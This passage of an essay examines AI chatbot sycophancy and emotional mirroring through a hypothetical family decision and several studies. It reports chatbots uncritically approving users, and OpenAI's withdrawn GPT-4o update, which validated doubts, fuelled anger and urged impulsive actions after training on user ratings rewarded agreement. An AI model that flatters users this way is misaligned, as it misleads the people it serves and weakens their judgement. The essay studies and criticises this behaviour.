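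In the first experiment, a friendly and emotional tone made no significant difference to whether people thought they were right or wanted to make amends. This suggests that approval affected their judgement with or without a show of feeling. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, a 2026 questionnaire study, people who rated chatbots with high and low sycophancy saw a very large difference in uncritical agreement (2.17 standard deviations) but a much smaller one in excitement (0.46). An experiment on sycophancy may therefore reveal little about mirrored emotion.

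Approval also affected these judgements about equally whether participants thought a person or an AI system had written the reply. The difference was not significant, although participants trusted the supposed person more. A flattering brother might therefore mislead Mara as much as a flattering chatbot would, and her trust in him would give him a further advantage.

The effects are hard to interpret because the researchers compared an approving chatbot with a disapproving one. According to the preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), one version of the chatbot in the live chats was told to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. Neither version had to consider who was in the right. Some of the difference could therefore arise because the disapproving chatbot made people feel guiltier than they should have.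 The researchers had no neutral condition, partly because participants often took neutral replies as approval.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) includes a control group as well as ordinary and more sycophantic chats. Participants who leaned one way moved slightly towards the middle after ordinary chats, but showed no clear shift after more sycophantic ones. If this pattern is general, a flattering chatbot may do harm more by failing to moderate people than by making them more extreme. That would fit the calculation about Tom's guilt, in which a brother who copies Mara is a problem more because he fails to catch her false alarms than because he misleads her. But the middle isn't always right. Someone who leans strongly against cruelty, for example, shouldn't want a chatbot to moderate her.

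We should also be careful about calling the effect on real conflicts a distortion. In the imagined conflicts, the forum had at least judged the person to be in the wrong. But the conflicts that participants brought to the live chat were deliberately ambiguous, and nobody heard the other side, so some of the people who became less willing to apologise may have done nothing wrong.

Mara feels guilty about the move. The sycophantic chatbot would have told her that she was being perfectly reasonable, while a chatbot that mirrored her feelings would have agreed that the plan was shameful. Both would fail her because neither response depends on how the move would affect her father, but they would push her in opposite directions. The experiments therefore show how approval affects people, but not what would happen if a chatbot endorsed someone's excessive guilt.

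### Knowing that a partner flatters

It seemed that Mara would lose very little by talking to a partner who only reflected her, as long as she knew he was doing this. A later experiment gives some reason to doubt this. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with a sycophantic chatbot. Some saw no label, while others saw a banner saying that the chatbot was AI, that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, or that this agreement could also harm their relationships and well-being.

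The two warnings about agreement made people trust the chatbot's morality slightly less, by 0.18 and 0.16 standard deviations. But the warnings had no significant effect on how far people thought they were in the right (−0.08 and −0.09) or on their willingness to make amends (0.06 and −0.01). People also didn't feel any less understood or cared for.

The study couldn't rule out a small but worthwhile benefit. The researchers had decided in advance that an effect of 0.15 standard deviations would be worth having, and their results for participants' belief that they were right are compatible with an effect of about 0.2. Every participant talked to a sycophantic chatbot, so the experiment can't show how much sycophantic influence there was for a warning to remove. Still, a general banner apparently does little, perhaps because people think the warning applies to others. A warning about her own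 case might help Mara more, such as being told that the chatbot had just approved of the opposite plan when Tom described it.

Cheng and colleagues found that flattery had a larger effect on people who thought its source was objective. Participants often called the sycophantic chatbot "fair" or "honest" even when it only echoed them. Mara would make a similar mistake if she treated Tom's copied guilt as a second opinion.

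The two experimental papers share several authors, use similar conflicts, and rely on versions of the same model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, so they are not independent replications. The larger survey of models dates from March to August 2025, and its percentages may not hold for the models people use in 2026. The effect on users may be more likely to persist with newer models, since it seems to depend on approval rather than on anything peculiar to one model.

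### The update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that came closer to mirroring users' emotions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people but also ended up "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions". The company finished releasing it on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to the company's first statement on the subject, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

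OpenAI thinks several changes combined to cause the problem. One was training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its answers. Users sometimes prefer agreement, so this probably made the model more agreeable. The company believes the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had kept flattery in check. It also admits that it had no specific test for sycophancy before release. It was researching mirroring and emotional reliance, but hadn't made this research part of the tests that a new version must pass.

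Before the release, some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI went ahead because its other tests looked good and the few users who tried the model liked it. This is roughly what we would expect from the laboratory studies. The guests of warm listeners tended to think more highly of the conversation, and Cheng and colleagues found that people rated sycophantic replies as better and were more willing to use the chatbot again. If people enjoy agreement, asking whether they like a partner is a bad way to find out whether it helps them think.

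The episode is useful because people were using the product for their own purposes, whereas the experimenters told their chatbots to flatter. But the account is one company's explanation of its own mistake, and it doesn't measure what happened to users. We don't know how many made a worse decision that weekend, or how many would have been just as angry anyway.

### A chatbot that argued with everyone

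If agreement makes people more confident, we might expect disagreement to make them reconsider. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 people at the University of Hong Kong. Each person rated how immoral eight actions were, from 1 to 9. In one, a manager promotes a relative who is bad at her job. After rating each action, they talked to a chatbot for five minutes. In half of the rounds they discussed the action, and in the other half something neutral, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. They then rated the action again, and 47 of them rated the actions a third time about two weeks later.

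When the chatbot discussed an action, it argued against the person's first rating, urging leniency if the rating was above 5 and strictness if it was below. If the rating was exactly 5, it chose a side at random. Among the 26 people in the analysis who had given low ratings, the average rose from 3.19 to 4.44 after the chat and was 4.67 two weeks later. High ratings, analysed for all 47 people who returned, fell from 7.48 to 6.98 and then to 6.81. Ratings after the neutral chats hardly changed.

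The researchers calculate an effect of 1.58 standard deviations for the immediate shift towards strictness and 0.83 for the shift towards leniency. They say the effects grew over the two weeks, but the second and third ratings did not differ significantly, so it is safer to say that the shift lasted. In contrast, the verdicts of the Munich dilemma groups mostly faded once people were alone.

A simpler possible explanation is regression to the mean. Someone who gives an unusually low rating, perhaps because she misread the question, will tend to give a higher one next time, and someone who gives an unusually high rating will tend to give a lower one. The chatbot nearly always pushed people in the direction their ratings would have tended to move anyway. The neutral chats are an imperfect check because the researchers averaged high and low ratings together, so movements in opposite directions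 would cancel out. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses excluded this explanation. A chatbot that discussed the same action without taking a side would have been a better comparison. It would also have shown whether people changed their minds because of the arguments or because they had five minutes to think.

The title's claim about "moral values" goes further than the evidence. The participants changed how immoral they called certain actions, while their views on punishment changed less consistently. Nobody measured whether they cared more about nepotism, felt indignant about it or would have sacrificed anything to prevent it. Like the person who thinks the Icelandic sagas are valuable, they may have changed a judgement without coming to hold a value. Participants also found the chatbot about as likeable and convincing as the neutral one, from which the researchers infer that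 they were unaware of its influence. But people can notice that someone is trying to persuade them and still like him.

This chatbot did the opposite of mirroring, but it wouldn't have been much use to Mara as a second opinion, because its position depended entirely on what the participant had said first. If Tom always disagreed with her, she could predict his reaction from her own, and after hearing it she would still be only 70 per cent sure that the plan wronged their father. But he might give her a good argument she hadn't thought of, which she could assess for herself.

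### Emotion representations inside language models

Other researchers have looked for something like emotions inside the models. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, and a pattern in these numbers may correspond to a particular emotion. Researchers call such a pattern an emotion vector. They can strengthen it artificially, which they call steering, to see whether the model's answers change.

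*Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers at the AI company Anthropic identified 171 emotion vectors that affect how a model behaves, and that steering also changed the behaviour of much smaller models. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) covers two openly available models, Apertus and Gemma. Within each, the main way the emotion vectors differed from one another matched how pleasant or unpleasant the emotions are, with correlations of up to 0.76 and 0.83.

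These findings make it harder to dismiss a model's emotional language as mere wording. But they address whether the patterns exist and what they do, not whether a model's pattern for guilt becomes stronger because the user feels guilty. To find out, researchers could describe the same care home to a model in the words of a guilty daughter and then of a relieved one, and compare the vectors. Even if the vector for guilt were stronger in the first case, the model might only be representing the daughter's guilt, just as the police interrogator has to keep track of the detainee's fear without being afraid himself.

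Anthropic's researchers also found that a model can appear composed while its vector for desperation is highly active. So Mara can't reliably tell from a chatbot's tone whether its internal state matches her troubled mood. The finding doesn't settle whether the model feels anything, which is what matters to Helton's argument about friendship. But Mara wants to check a decision, so it's more useful for her to know whether the chatbot's advice changes with her mood, and she can test that without looking inside it.

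### From one person's attitude to a joint decision

Almost all of these researchers measured what one person felt or thought after a conversation. None of them asked two people to reach an answer that both could accept as their own. The guests of warm listeners didn't have to decide anything about the film, and the people who discussed a quarrel with a chatbot were deciding how to treat somebody who wasn't there. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention that other person's point of view. So if Mara talks to a chatbot before she talks to Tom, she may arrive more certain that she is right and less interested in why he disagrees.

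Researchers could study joint decisions more directly by recruiting pairs of siblings who are choosing care for a parent. In half of the pairs, each sibling would write down a reaction to a care home before hearing the other's. In the rest, one sibling would always hear the other's reaction before giving their own. The researchers could then see which group noticed more problems, and whether both siblings still supported the decision six months later.

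If the pairs who reacted independently did much better, that would be good evidence that mirroring harms joint deliberation, but not that shared emotion is part of sharing a value. Gilbert, Bratman and Helm could all accept this result, as they could the result of the imagined study of couples in which one partner has a brain injury. If mirroring turned out to be harmless, Helm could still say that a brother who only mirrored his sister didn't share her value, however good their decision was.
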